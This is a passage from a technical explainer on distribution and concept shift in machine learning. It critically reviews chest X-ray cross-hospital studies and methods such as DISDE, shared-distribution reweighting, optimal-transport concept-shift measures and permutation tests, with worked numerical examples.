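The best-known study of disagreement between hospitals' models is *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020). (Its first author, Joseph Paul Cohen, is not the Cohen of Cohen's kappa.) The study used over 200,000 chest X-rays from four large public datasets, keeping one frontal image per patient. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports.

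| Dataset | Origin | Images | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 30,000 | NegBio program |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 62,000 | physicians for 27%, a neural network for the rest |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 64,000 | CheXpert program |
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, Massachusetts | 45,000 | both programs, separately |

Cohen and colleagues added a small dataset from Indiana and two sets of NIH images that radiologists had relabelled by hand, one for Google and one for a competition on the website Kaggle. The datasets use different lists of findings, so they went through the descriptions by hand and matched 18 labels that at least some of the datasets share.

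For each dataset they trained three DenseNets, a common type of neural network for images, from different random starting points, and averaged their outputs. They then recalibrated the outputs on each test set. For each finding, they looked for the threshold t that gave the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and moved it to 0.5 by replacing an output x with

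x / (2t) if x ≤ t, and 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − t)) otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.8, an output of 0.79 becomes 0.49 and still counts as negative, while 0.9 becomes 0.75. This rescaling keeps a badly placed threshold from being mistaken for a failure to generalise, but it hides any real difference in how much evidence two hospitals need before they record a disease. It also requires labels from the test set, so nobody could reproduce these kappa values in a deployment domain without labels.

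Cohen and colleagues first compared AUC across datasets. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion (fluid around the lungs) transferred best. Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well. Infiltration, a loose term for abnormal density in the lung, did worst, and Cohen and colleagues describe its results as inverted between NIH and PadChest. For pneumonia, the NIH model did poorly on the other datasets, and the other models did poorly on NIH but well elsewhere.

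A model trained on all the datasets together beat almost every other model. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to its training data including data from the hospital it was tested on, and they checked this by leaving out each dataset in turn.

They then computed kappa on each test set between the model trained on that dataset and each of the others. Models that differed only in their random starting point had a kappa of 75% to 86%, which Cohen and colleagues treat as the upper limit for models from different hospitals. This limit is only rough, because training on the same cases raises agreement between the single models, while the comparison between hospitals used averages of three models, which are less noisy.

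Cohen and colleagues found that models trained on data from different hospitals agreed poorly on uncommon findings, and that agreement did not correspond to performance. Most models agreed with each other on cardiomegaly but not with the NIH model, which still performed well on most test sets. Some models agreed closely but performed badly.

### How agreement and performance come apart

Two good models can disagree because they make different mistakes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients in the kappa example have the disease, and that each model correctly classifies 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. If the models' mistakes are independent, their predictions produce exactly the table in that example. Kappa is only 0.17, although each model would have an AUC of about 0.88 if its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Of the 320 disagreements, 288 concern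 healthy patients. If half of the patients were ill, the same two models would have a kappa of 0.36. Low agreement on rare findings is therefore expected even when every hospital uses the same concept.

Two models can also agree with each other but disagree with the test set's labels. If someone flipped 30% of the labels at random in a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, two models that diagnosed every patient correctly would still agree on every case, but each would have an AUC of 0.7. Models could also agree but score poorly if both had learned one definition of pneumonia and the test set used another, or if both relied on a misleading feature of the images. In the last case there may be no concept shift.

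### Labels or images?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a shift in the labels, not in the images, causes poor generalisation. One of their arguments is that over half of the findings transferred well while the rest varied widely, which they would not expect from covariate shift alone. But a change in the images could affect some findings more than others. Shrinking an X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, as they did, leaves the outline of the heart easy to see but may erase a hairline fracture.

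Rare labels are another possible explanation, since a model cannot learn much from a few dozen positive examples, but the label counts only partly support it. Edema transferred well although NIH had just 82 positive images and PadChest 108. Infiltration transferred worst, with 3,604 positive images in NIH and 4,438 in PadChest. Rarity may still have hurt the NIH model for pneumonia, which had 168 positive images.

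The relabelled NIH images are stronger evidence because the picture stays the same and only the labeller changes. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement by F1, which here is twice the number of images that both labellers mark as positive, divided by the total number of positive marks. For pneumonia it was as low as 10%, partly because they also counted Kaggle's lung opacity label as pneumonia, which made 9,555 of 30,227 Kaggle images positive. A fairer comparison is between Kaggle's and Google's labels for lung opacity, which had an F1 of 73%. Google's three readers did not all agree on a similar finding in 10% of images. Radiologists therefore do label the same image differently, but less often than the pneumonia figure suggests.

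Cohen and colleagues also trained a single network with a separate output for each combination of dataset and finding, 90 in all. Each output had its own weights for the same set of image features. They added a penalty that pulled together the weights for the same finding in different datasets. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still stayed apart, which suggests that the best prediction from the same features differed between datasets. But they trained each output only on images from its own dataset, so differences between the images could also have contributed.

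Such differences are easy for a network to detect. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier to tell from the image alone which of the same four datasets it came from. It recognised 90% of CheXpert images and nearly all of the others. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also reports dataset bias in large open X-ray collections, based on tests that used a range of models and included contour images. A diagnostic model could use such cues as a shortcut, for instance if one hospital uses its portable scanner mostly for very ill patients. Neither result shows how often diagnostic models do this.

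Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, found that a model trained on MIMIC-CXR had a mean AUC of 0.76 on CheXpert, close to the 0.80 of CheXpert's own model and well above the 0.68 of the NIH model. Similar labels could explain this, since the same program can label both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but similar images could explain it equally well, since the two datasets also have similar pixel intensities.

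Rafferty and Rajan got a very different result for the same pair. Their seven types of network, trained on MIMIC-CXR, had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, hardly better than chance. The same program had labelled both datasets, so a difference between labelling programs cannot explain this result. The type of network also mattered a great deal in some cases. When trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, one type had an AUC of 0.88 and another 0.54. Both used the same images and labels, so much of such a gap must come from what each network happened to learn.

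Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to check 120 labels from each of these two datasets. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of them. Of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, the original report supported the radiologists in 64. This weakens another of Cohen and colleagues' conclusions, that better labelling software may not help because the differences are between radiologists. Cohen and colleagues had noted that, excluding uncertain labels, the two programs differed on at most 0.6% of MIMIC-CXR images for any finding. But both programs can make the same mistake, such as reading "no pneumonia" as pneumonia. The overall rate can also be small even when the programs differ greatly on a rare finding. For example, one program marked 972 images as showing a fracture and the other marked 696.

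### Changing only the labels

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Two radiologists labelled X-rays of 650 patients in Cambridge without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Fytas and colleagues tested many models against both sets of labels, including models from the software library that Cohen and colleagues had released. The table gives the AUC of five of these, none trained on Cambridge data, against the image labels and against one radiologist's report labels.

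| Training data | Consolidation, image labels | Consolidation, report labels | Effusion, image labels | Effusion, report labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PadChest | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CheXpert | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert program | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR, NegBio program | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For consolidation, changing the labels lowered the AUC by as much as 0.11 while the images and models stayed the same. The two sets of labels had a kappa of only about 0.22 for this finding. Fytas and colleagues explain that telling consolidation from other opacities often depends on the patient's history, which the person writing a report may know but someone looking only at the image does not. As with English proficiency in the census data, the input lacks a variable that affects the label.

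The two sets of labels agreed best on effusion, with a kappa of about 0.55, and switching between them changed the AUC of these models by at most 0.04. But when the models were all scored against the same image labels, their AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 depending on where they had trained. The choice of test labels cannot explain this range. Differences between the training labels might explain it, but so might differences in the training images, the mix of patients or the training run.

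The two MIMIC-CXR models were trained on the same collection of images, with labels from different programs. For consolidation, they scored 0.66 and 0.81 against the image labels but 0.68 and 0.70 against the reports. Without repeated training runs, there is no way to know whether the labeling programs or chance caused the larger gap.

Comparisons between hospitals still tend to change labels and images at once. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared results on PadChest and NIH images, but calls the comparison exploratory because the two centres differed in both labels and images.

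The evidence supports a weaker claim than Cohen and colleagues make. Differences in labelling are real and sometimes large, but nobody has ruled out the images as a cause. What a hospital should do depends on the cause. Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning a model on local data, because it may only learn the local labelling habits, and suggest naming each output after its source, as in "NIH pneumonia". Pooch and colleagues, who blamed differences between the images as well as the labelling programs, suggest fine-tuning on a small dataset from the machines the hospital will use.

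## Restricting the comparison to inputs that both domains contain

A model trained on one hospital's X-rays returns a probability for any image, even a kind that the hospital never produced. If its prediction for such an image differs from that of another hospital's model, the cause may not be a difference in how the two hospitals label images. Comparing how inputs relate to labels in the two domains therefore requires inputs that occur in both.

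### Why P(Y|X) has no value outside a domain

The problem goes back to the definition of conditional probability, as Chen and Xia (2025) explain in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*. For a label that is 0 or 1, P(Y=1|X=x) is any function that satisfies

P(Y = 1 and X ∈ B) = ∫_B P(Y = 1|X = x) dP(x)

for every set of inputs B. If a domain never produces inputs in B, both sides are zero whatever values the function takes there. Every value is then equally correct.

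Suppose a lender has records of repaid and defaulted loans from two states, P and Q, and the only input is the borrower's type of work.

| Borrowers | Share in P | Share in Q | Default rate in P | Default rate in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Seasonal | 0% | 30% | – | 60% |

A model trained in P still returns some default probability g for seasonal workers, but g depends on the type of model, not on any loan. Averaged over Q's borrowers, the squared gap between the two states' models is

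0.4 × (0.4 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − g)²,

which is 0.016 if g happens to be 0.6 and 0.124 if it is 0. The first part reflects a real difference between the states. The second is extrapolation. The integrals in the NICO++ measure have the same flaw whenever one domain contains inputs that the other lacks.

### The shared distribution

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by averaging over a third distribution of inputs, which they call the shared distribution. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the two domains, its frequency in the shared distribution is

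s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is high where both frequencies are high and zero where either is zero. For the lender it gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 for salaried borrowers, 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2 for the self-employed and 0 for seasonal workers. Dividing these values by their sum gives a shared distribution that is half salaried and half self-employed. The mean squared gap is now 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, whatever the value of g.

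Other formulas are also reasonable. Taking the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would give 43% salaried and 57% self-employed. Using p(x) + q(x) only where the smaller frequency is at least a fraction ε of the larger gives 53% and 47% if ε is at most 0.5, but salaried borrowers are excluded if ε is higher. Cai and colleagues prefer to avoid such an arbitrary cutoff, and found that the choice of formula made little difference to their conclusions.

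With many input variables, p(x) and q(x) are hard to estimate, but the formula needs only their ratio, and a classifier can supply that. The analyst pools inputs from both domains and trains a classifier to predict which domain each came from. With equal numbers from each, an ideal classifier gives the probability of Q as

π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Weighting each case from P by π(x) and each case from Q by 1 − π(x) makes both samples follow the shared distribution. For the lender, π is 1/3 for salaried borrowers, 1/2 for the self-employed and 1 for the third group. In P, the total weight is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 for salaried borrowers and 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for the self-employed. In Q, it is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for salaried borrowers, 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for the self-employed and 0.3 × 0 = 0 for the third group.

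If a fraction α of the pool comes from Q, the weights become

w_P = π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and w_Q = (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].

The correction is needed because, when the pool has five cases from P for every one from Q, an input equally common in both states has a π of 1/6 instead of 1/2.

These weights, q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), are also more stable than the usual weights for covariate shift, q(x)/p(x), because they cannot exceed 1. The usual weight for an input 100 times as common in Q as in P is 100, so a few such cases could dominate the average. A classifier that has memorised its training cases gives them probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes the domains appear to share no inputs, so the weights should come from its predictions on held-out cases.

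### DISDE: one model under two label relationships

Cai and colleagues use the shared distribution to explain why a model does worse in a new domain. Their method, DISDE (DIstribution Shift DEcomposition), evaluates a single model f. Let R_P(x) be its expected loss at input x if labels are distributed as in P, and R_Q(x) its expected loss if they are distributed as in Q. Because f makes the same prediction in both cases, the two losses can differ only if P(Y|X) differs between the domains at x.

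Suppose the lender's model, trained in P, predicts that everyone will repay. Its error rate in each group is then the group's default rate, 14% in P and 37% in Q. DISDE splits this increase of 23 percentage points into three parts, writing E_S for an average over the shared distribution.

| Source of the increase | Formula | Lender's model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar inputs that are hard | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | 15% − 14% = 1 point | reweight the training data |
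| Changed label relationship | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | 25% − 15% = 10 points | new labels from Q, or more input variables |
| Inputs that are rare or absent in P | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | 37% − 25% = 12 points | labelled examples of these inputs |

To estimate E_S[R_Q], the analyst only has to take a weighted average of the model's losses on labelled cases from Q, using the classifier's weights. This needs enough labels to test a model in Q, but not as many as training one would. Cai and colleagues also prove that, under some regularity conditions, the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so the analyst can compute confidence intervals, and that no other estimator has a lower variance.

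In their main example, a model that predicts whether people have a job was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. Namkoong's talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* attributes the change in P(Y|X) to a missing variable, education, which affects employment but which the model did not use.

The talk also describes two tests with artificial changes in the mix of ages, in which DISDE gave the results one would expect. When the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and then tested on the general population, DISDE attributed the drop in performance to new inputs, such as older people. When the training data instead had too many young people, DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to familiar inputs that were hard to predict.

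The part of the performance drop attributed to a changed relationship between inputs and labels covers only shared inputs. If the relationship also differs at an input that is common in Q but very rare in P, most of the resulting drop counts as covariate shift. The split is therefore partly a convention, and Cai and colleagues call the division between the two covariate-shift terms somewhat arbitrary.

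DISDE also differs from a comparison of two models because it averages signed changes in error rate, which can cancel out. With two possible labels and 0–1 loss, a fixed prediction's error rate at x rises or falls by the gap between the two domains' probabilities. If Q's default rates were 20% for salaried borrowers and 10% for the self-employed, the rise and the fall would cancel and the term would be zero. Models trained separately in the two states would still differ by 10 points for every shared borrower.

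The term can also be large when a new model would not help. In the original example it is 10 points, but "will repay" is still the best prediction for both shared groups in Q. Q's own model would therefore make the same errors on those groups, and the excess cross-loss on them would be zero under 0–1 loss.

### Finding where the models differ

DISDE gives a total for the shared inputs but does not locate the change. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used on their census data does this by training a model in each domain:

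1. Train a domain classifier on the pooled inputs and compute the weights w_P and w_Q.
2. Train f_P on labelled cases from P and f_Q on labelled cases from Q, using these weights. Both models then concentrate on the shared inputs.
3. Compute the gap |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for every input in the pooled data.
4. Train a shallow decision tree h to predict the gap from the input variables, with weights that give both domains the same total influence.
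5. Report the regions where h(x) is at least b, a threshold that the analyst chooses.

A decision tree splits the data by one variable at a time, so each region is described by a short, readable list of conditions. For the lender, a single split would separate self-employed borrowers, where the gap is 0.2, from salaried borrowers, where it is 0. Liu and colleagues show that the standard rule for choosing splits is equivalent to searching for the regions with the largest discrepancy.

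Reweighting in step 2 also helps when the models are too simple to fit every input well. Such models fit common inputs more closely, so two of them could differ merely because they were trained on different mixes of inputs.

The algorithm doesn't test whether the differences it finds could be due to chance. Even if the two models were trained on random samples from the same state, it would still find some region where they differed most. Liu and colleagues present their case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

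### From California to Puerto Rico

DISDE attributed 89% of the Californian income model's 10.3-percentage-point fall in accuracy in Puerto Rico to a change in P(Y|X). The accuracies in the conference paper differ by only 9.6 points, but another version, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports 81.7% and 71.4%, which differ by 10.3 points.

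With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the algorithm picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. With neural networks, it picked out college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than about 35 hours a week in any occupation. Both regions consist of college-educated women who work full-time, but only the XGBoost region is limited to certain occupations, which were the reason Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered.

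Their suspicion still proved useful, since adding English proficiency (the census variable ENG) reduced the fall in accuracy to 2.1 points. A model trained only on Californians became much more accurate in Puerto Rico, which could only have happened if the link between English and income was similar enough in both places. A smaller P(Y|X) term alone would have been weak evidence, because any variable that identifies the domain reduces the overlap between domains, leaving fewer inputs at which P(Y|X) can differ.

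Liu and colleagues also tested whether the region could guide the collection of new labels. They added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, drawn either at random or only from the region that XGBoost had found. Across five types of model, the targeted cases raised accuracy more than the random ones. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary. The comparison also doesn't count the labels used to find the region, which were enough to train a model for Puerto Rico. An organisation with that many labels could use them directly. Liu and colleagues also warn that collecting extra data on people in such a region may raise ethical and privacy concerns when those people belong to marginalised groups.

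Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for looking at subgroups in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*. A model's performance rarely falls evenly across groups, so knowing which groups lose most, and how, helps an organisation correct the model for them with fewer side effects on others.

### How often the label relationship dominates

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to seven selected pairs of domains, using their best XGBoost model for each.

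| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
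| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an artificial check in which Liu and colleagues drew both samples from California and varied only the mix of ages. Age is one of the model's inputs, so this selection cannot change P(Y|X), and the correct answer is 0%.

The type of shift also affects how to choose a model. Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and compared every model's accuracy in the source and target domains. In the last two rows, differences in source accuracy explained 75% and 84% of the variation in target accuracy. In the other five rows, they explained between 4% and 51%, so the most accurate model in the source domain was often not the most accurate in the target domain.

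Liu and colleagues report that changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of their 169 pairs, but they also give other figures. In the introduction, they attribute the fall in 80% of the pairs "primarily" to changes in P(Y|X), and Namkoong repeats this number. If the cutoff is 60% of the fall instead of half, the share of pairs drops from 87% to 70%. The paper also uses 169 both for all possible pairs in the chosen settings and for the pairs with a fall of more than 8 points, so it is unclear which pairs the percentages cover. By all of these figures, changes in P(Y|X) account for most of the fall in most pairs, but the exact share of pairs is uncertain.

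### When the domains barely overlap

Restricting the comparison to shared inputs works only if there are enough of them. The shared distribution always adds up to 100%, even if it represents very few real cases. A useful check is the quantity

2 Σ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where the sum runs over all inputs. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for domains with no input in common. For the lender it is 0.8. If two domains had 4,000 labelled cases each but only 1% of each were of a kind found in both, the comparison would rest on 40 cases per domain. An error rate of 25% measured on 40 cases has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

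This restriction is hard to apply to medical images. Cai and colleagues define shared inputs as those that a classifier cannot confidently assign to the right domain. By that definition, the chest X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan studied share few images, because their classifier could nearly always identify which collection an image came from.

Describing the inputs more coarsely can make the domains overlap more. DISDE can use any function Z of the data in place of X, such as a few chosen variables or the features that a neural network computes from an image. Leaving out scanner marks, for instance, would make two hospitals' images more alike. But DISDE then compares P(Y|Z) across the domains, which can differ even if P(Y|X) is the same everywhere. If Z leaves out the patient's age, two hospitals with the same disease risk at every age can still differ in P(Y|Z) because one has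 older patients.

### Pairing nearby inputs

Chen and Xia's solution is to compare inputs that are close to each other instead of identical. They pair the two domains' inputs by optimal transport, which treats the source's distribution of inputs as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move it into the shape of the target's. A plan γ gives the amount that moves from each source input x_S to each target input x_T. The best plan minimises

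Σ d(x_S, x_T) γ(x_S, x_T) + β H(γ),

where d is the distance between the inputs and H measures how far the plan is from pairing inputs at random. A positive β ensures that there is exactly one best plan.

Chen and Xia then define concept shift as the average distance between P_S(Y|x_S) and P_T(Y|x_T) over the pairs in this plan. For a binary label, this is the mean of |p_S(x_S) − p_T(x_T)|. Each probability is evaluated at an input from its own domain, so the measure is defined even if the domains share no inputs. If the two input distributions are identical and β is 0, every input pairs with itself and the measure equals the ordinary mean gap.

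It also gives a limit on a model's error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + a × (transport cost) + b × (concept shift).

Here a and b depend on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. Chen and Xia (2026) tested this limit on the task of predicting the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state. They trained a model on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others, and the estimated limit followed the actual errors closely. It also rose and fell with the error on two image datasets, although on PACS it was much looser.

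Reading the measure as evidence of a changed concept also requires assuming that label probabilities change little between the paired inputs. Suppose that in two states the default rate depends on income in the same way: 40% for incomes of $20,000, 30% for $30,000 and 20% for $40,000. In the source state, half the borrowers earn $20,000 and half earn $30,000, while in the target state half earn $30,000 and half earn $40,000. Every way of pairing them moves borrowers by $10,000 on average and gives a measured concept shift of 0.10. Yet the default rate at $30,000, the only shared income, is the same in both states, and the whole 0.10 arises because the default rate falls as income rises.

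Chen and Xia assume such smoothness only to prove that their estimate converges. They require label probabilities to change by at most L times the distance between two inputs. In the example, L is 1 percentage point per $1,000, so an average move of $10,000 can produce up to 10 points of apparent concept shift. The limit on the error remains valid, because a model can lose accuracy through either concept shift or distance between inputs. But the enzyme result does not establish Chen and Xia's conclusion that the relationship between features and temperature differs between families. With 20 numerical features, exact matches between families are unlikely, so part of the measured shift may come from distance.

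Whether the smoothness assumption holds also depends on how distance is measured. Two X-rays can be nearly identical pixel by pixel even though only one shows a hairline fracture. For images, Chen and Xia measure distance between a network's internal features, so the result depends on which details the network has learned to discard.

Noisy labels cause a separate error. The true probabilities are unknown, so Chen and Xia's estimate compares the actual labels of paired cases. Two patients with the same 60% risk will have different diagnoses 48% of the time. In the blood-marker example, comparing two samples from hospital A by pairing patients with the same marker would give an estimated concept shift of about 0.21 instead of 0. For hospitals A and D, the estimate would be 0.32 instead of 0.20. Chen and Xia prove that the overestimate is at most the sum of the square roots of the two domains'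 unavoidable squared losses, and expect it to be small where inputs predict labels well. For hospital A compared with itself, that limit is 0.65, which is too high to rule out a large error. Running the same estimate on two random halves of one hospital's data would show how large a value to expect from noise alone.

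## When models disagree although the concept is the same

Two source models can give different predictions for an input that is common in both domains, even if P(Y|X) is the same in both. A model's predictions also depend on chance, the size of its training set, how strongly the training method favours simple functions, and which functions the model can represent.

### Random starts and random samples

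Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because training starts from random weights. Training on a new sample from the same domain adds more variation. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies both effects in a simple type of network. It compares pairs of models that share only their training data, only their random weights, or neither. Disagreement is largest when they share neither, as with models from two hospitals. A baseline that varies only the random start, like the one in the chest X-ray study, is therefore too low.

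The effect of sampling is easy to calculate for a model that simply predicts the observed frequency of illness in each group of patients. If the true probability in a group is p, and two samples contain n₁ and n₂ patients from that group, the expected squared gap between the two predictions is

p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

For two samples of 500 patients each from hospital A, the expected squared gap, averaged over both marker groups, is 0.0012, much smaller than the true mean squared gap of 0.053 between A and D. If the records instead divided patients into 50 equally common groups, with the same average uncertainty about the label, each sample would have only 10 patients per group, and the expected gap within hospital A would be 0.021.

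The expected squared gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. With 10 patients from one hospital and 1,000 from another, it is 0.101 × p(1 − p), and adding patients from the second hospital cannot reduce it below 0.1 × p(1 − p).

### Unequal samples and different regularisation

Sample size also affects how complicated a model people choose. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, give an example with 10 treated people and many untreated ones, where treatment raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1. A careful analyst fits a straight line to the 10 treated points, while the untreated group has enough data to support a more complicated function with jumps at 0 and 0.5. Both choices are sensible, but the difference between the two fitted functions also has jumps, although the true difference is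 constant.

Regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, can have the same effect automatically. Suppose the true relation in two domains is y = x plus noise, and the training method minimises the sum of squared errors plus 100 times the squared slope. The expected slope is then

Σx² / (Σx² + 100).

If Σx² is 900 in the larger domain and 100 in the smaller one, the expected slopes are 0.9 and 0.5. The models differ systematically even though the relation, the type of model and the penalty are the same.

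Penalising two neural networks separately keeps each function simple, but not necessarily the difference between them. Curth and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* that this favours finding differences even where none exist. One of their remedies is to train both networks together and penalise the difference between their weights. When the goal is to detect concept shift, however, a strong penalty could also hide a real difference.

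### Two straight lines through one curve

A model that is too simple for the task can disagree with another even with unlimited data and no noise. Suppose y = x² in both domains. Inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2] in domain 1 and over [1, 3] in domain 2, and an analyst fits a straight line to each domain by least squares. For inputs spread evenly between a and b, the best line has slope a + b and passes through the average point. The two lines are

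f₁(x) = 2x − 2/3 and f₂(x) = 4x − 11/3.

On the shared range [1, 2] they differ by

f₁(x) − f₂(x) = 3 − 2x,

which is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 2. The mean squared gap there is 1/3, but there is no concept shift. Checking how well each model does at home would not reveal the problem, since the lines explain 94% and 98% of the variance of y in their own domains.

If the models are too simple, the analyst therefore has to restrict or reweight the training data as well as restrict the comparison to shared inputs. Refitting both lines on [1, 2] removes the disagreement, because the line is then 3x − 13/6 in both domains. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used on census data trains both models with weights that favour shared inputs.

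Comparing losses on the shared range would also have given the right answer here. Both original lines have a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09, on [1, 2], so neither has an excess loss there. But the errors are equal only because the example is symmetric. Over all of domain 2, the line from domain 1 has an excess cross-loss of 2.33.

*Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that if the true relation is curved, the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs fall. With many input variables, this effect can be nearly impossible to diagnose from summaries of one variable at a time. Its sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends this to other types of regression and calls a model well specified if the best fit does not depend on the distribution of inputs. This suggests that a model can be checked within a single domain by refitting it with different weights on the inputs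 and seeing whether its predictions change by more than chance would explain.

However, refitting on shared inputs can't make a poor model informative. If the relation in domain 2 were exactly y = 3x − 13/6, the two refitted lines would again be identical, and the analyst would miss a real concept shift.

### The within-domain baseline

The simplest way to measure chance disagreement is to compare models from the same domain:

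1. Split the labelled cases from each domain at random into two halves of equal size. If one domain has more cases, use only as many as the other has.
2. Train a model on each half, with the same method and settings but a different random start.
3. Run all the models on the same shared inputs. Compute the mean squared gap between models from the same domain and between models from different domains.
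4. Repeat with new splits and average the results.

Let G_AD be the average gap between models from domains A and D, and G_AA and G_DD the averages within each domain. If V_A and V_D are the variances of the models' predictions across samples and training runs, then G_AA = 2V_A and G_DD = 2V_D, while G_AD is V_A + V_D plus the squared difference between the average models. That difference is therefore

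G_AD − (G_AA + G_DD)/2.

For hospitals A and D, with 500 patients in each half, the expected values are 0.0546 for G_AD, 0.0012 for G_AA and 0.0013 for G_DD. The subtraction gives 0.053, the true mean squared gap. The formula does not hold for label disagreement, where the baseline is only a rough guide.

This baseline accounts for random starts and finite samples, and the equal sample sizes remove one reason the models might be regularised differently. The baseline does not account for models that are too simple. With plenty of data, two lines fitted to halves of domain 1 would be nearly identical, so the baseline would be close to 0 while the gap between domains stayed at 1/3. A gap well above the baseline shows that the average models differ, but it does not show why they differ.

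### Shuffling the domain labels

A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value. The analyst pools the cases from both domains and randomly reassigns the domain labels, keeping the original sample sizes. The analyst then trains a new model on each shuffled domain, measures the gap, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

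This works if shuffling doesn't change the distribution of the data when there is no concept shift. That requires P(X), as well as P(Y|X), to be the same in both domains. Plain shuffling therefore tests whether the whole joint distribution P(X,Y) is the same.

With the two straight lines, the test reports a difference although the concept is the same, because P(X) differs between the domains. After shuffling, both domains contain inputs from the whole range of 0 to 3, and both lines are close to 3x − 5/3. The real gap of 1/3 then looks extreme compared with the gaps after shuffling.

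This problem remains even when the model is well specified. Suppose two hospitals are equally large, but of 1,000 patients who share the same input, 10 come from one hospital and 990 from the other. The real gap in predictions has a variance of 0.101 × p(1 − p). After shuffling, each hospital has about 500 of these patients, and the variance falls to 0.004 × p(1 − p). Chance alone would typically make the real gap about five times as large as the shuffled ones.

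*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) uses a shuffle that roughly preserves each domain's mix of inputs. A domain classifier can estimate the propensity π(x), the probability that a case with input x comes from the second domain. The shuffle assigns cases to the second domain according to π(x), keeping both sample sizes fixed. In the straight-line example, the shuffled domains would again cover [0, 2] and [1, 3] and produce the same two lines, so the real gap would no longer look unusual.

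Moskvichev and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any sample size, if the propensity is known and always strictly between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't require the models to be correct. But with source domains, the analyst normally has to estimate the propensity, and then the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

### Tests of equal P(Y|X)

Conditional two-sample tests check whether two domains have the same P(Y|X). Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that if inputs and labels are continuous and nothing else is known about them, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% can't detect any particular difference more than 5% of the time. Continuous inputs almost never repeat exactly, so a single, very irregular relation could have produced both samples. Every useful test therefore has to make some further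 assumption, such as that the relation is smooth. This limit on detection does not apply to the blood-marker example, where many patients share each input.

There are several approaches:

- **Conditional independence tests** check whether the label is independent of the domain once the input is known, which is the same hypothesis in other words.
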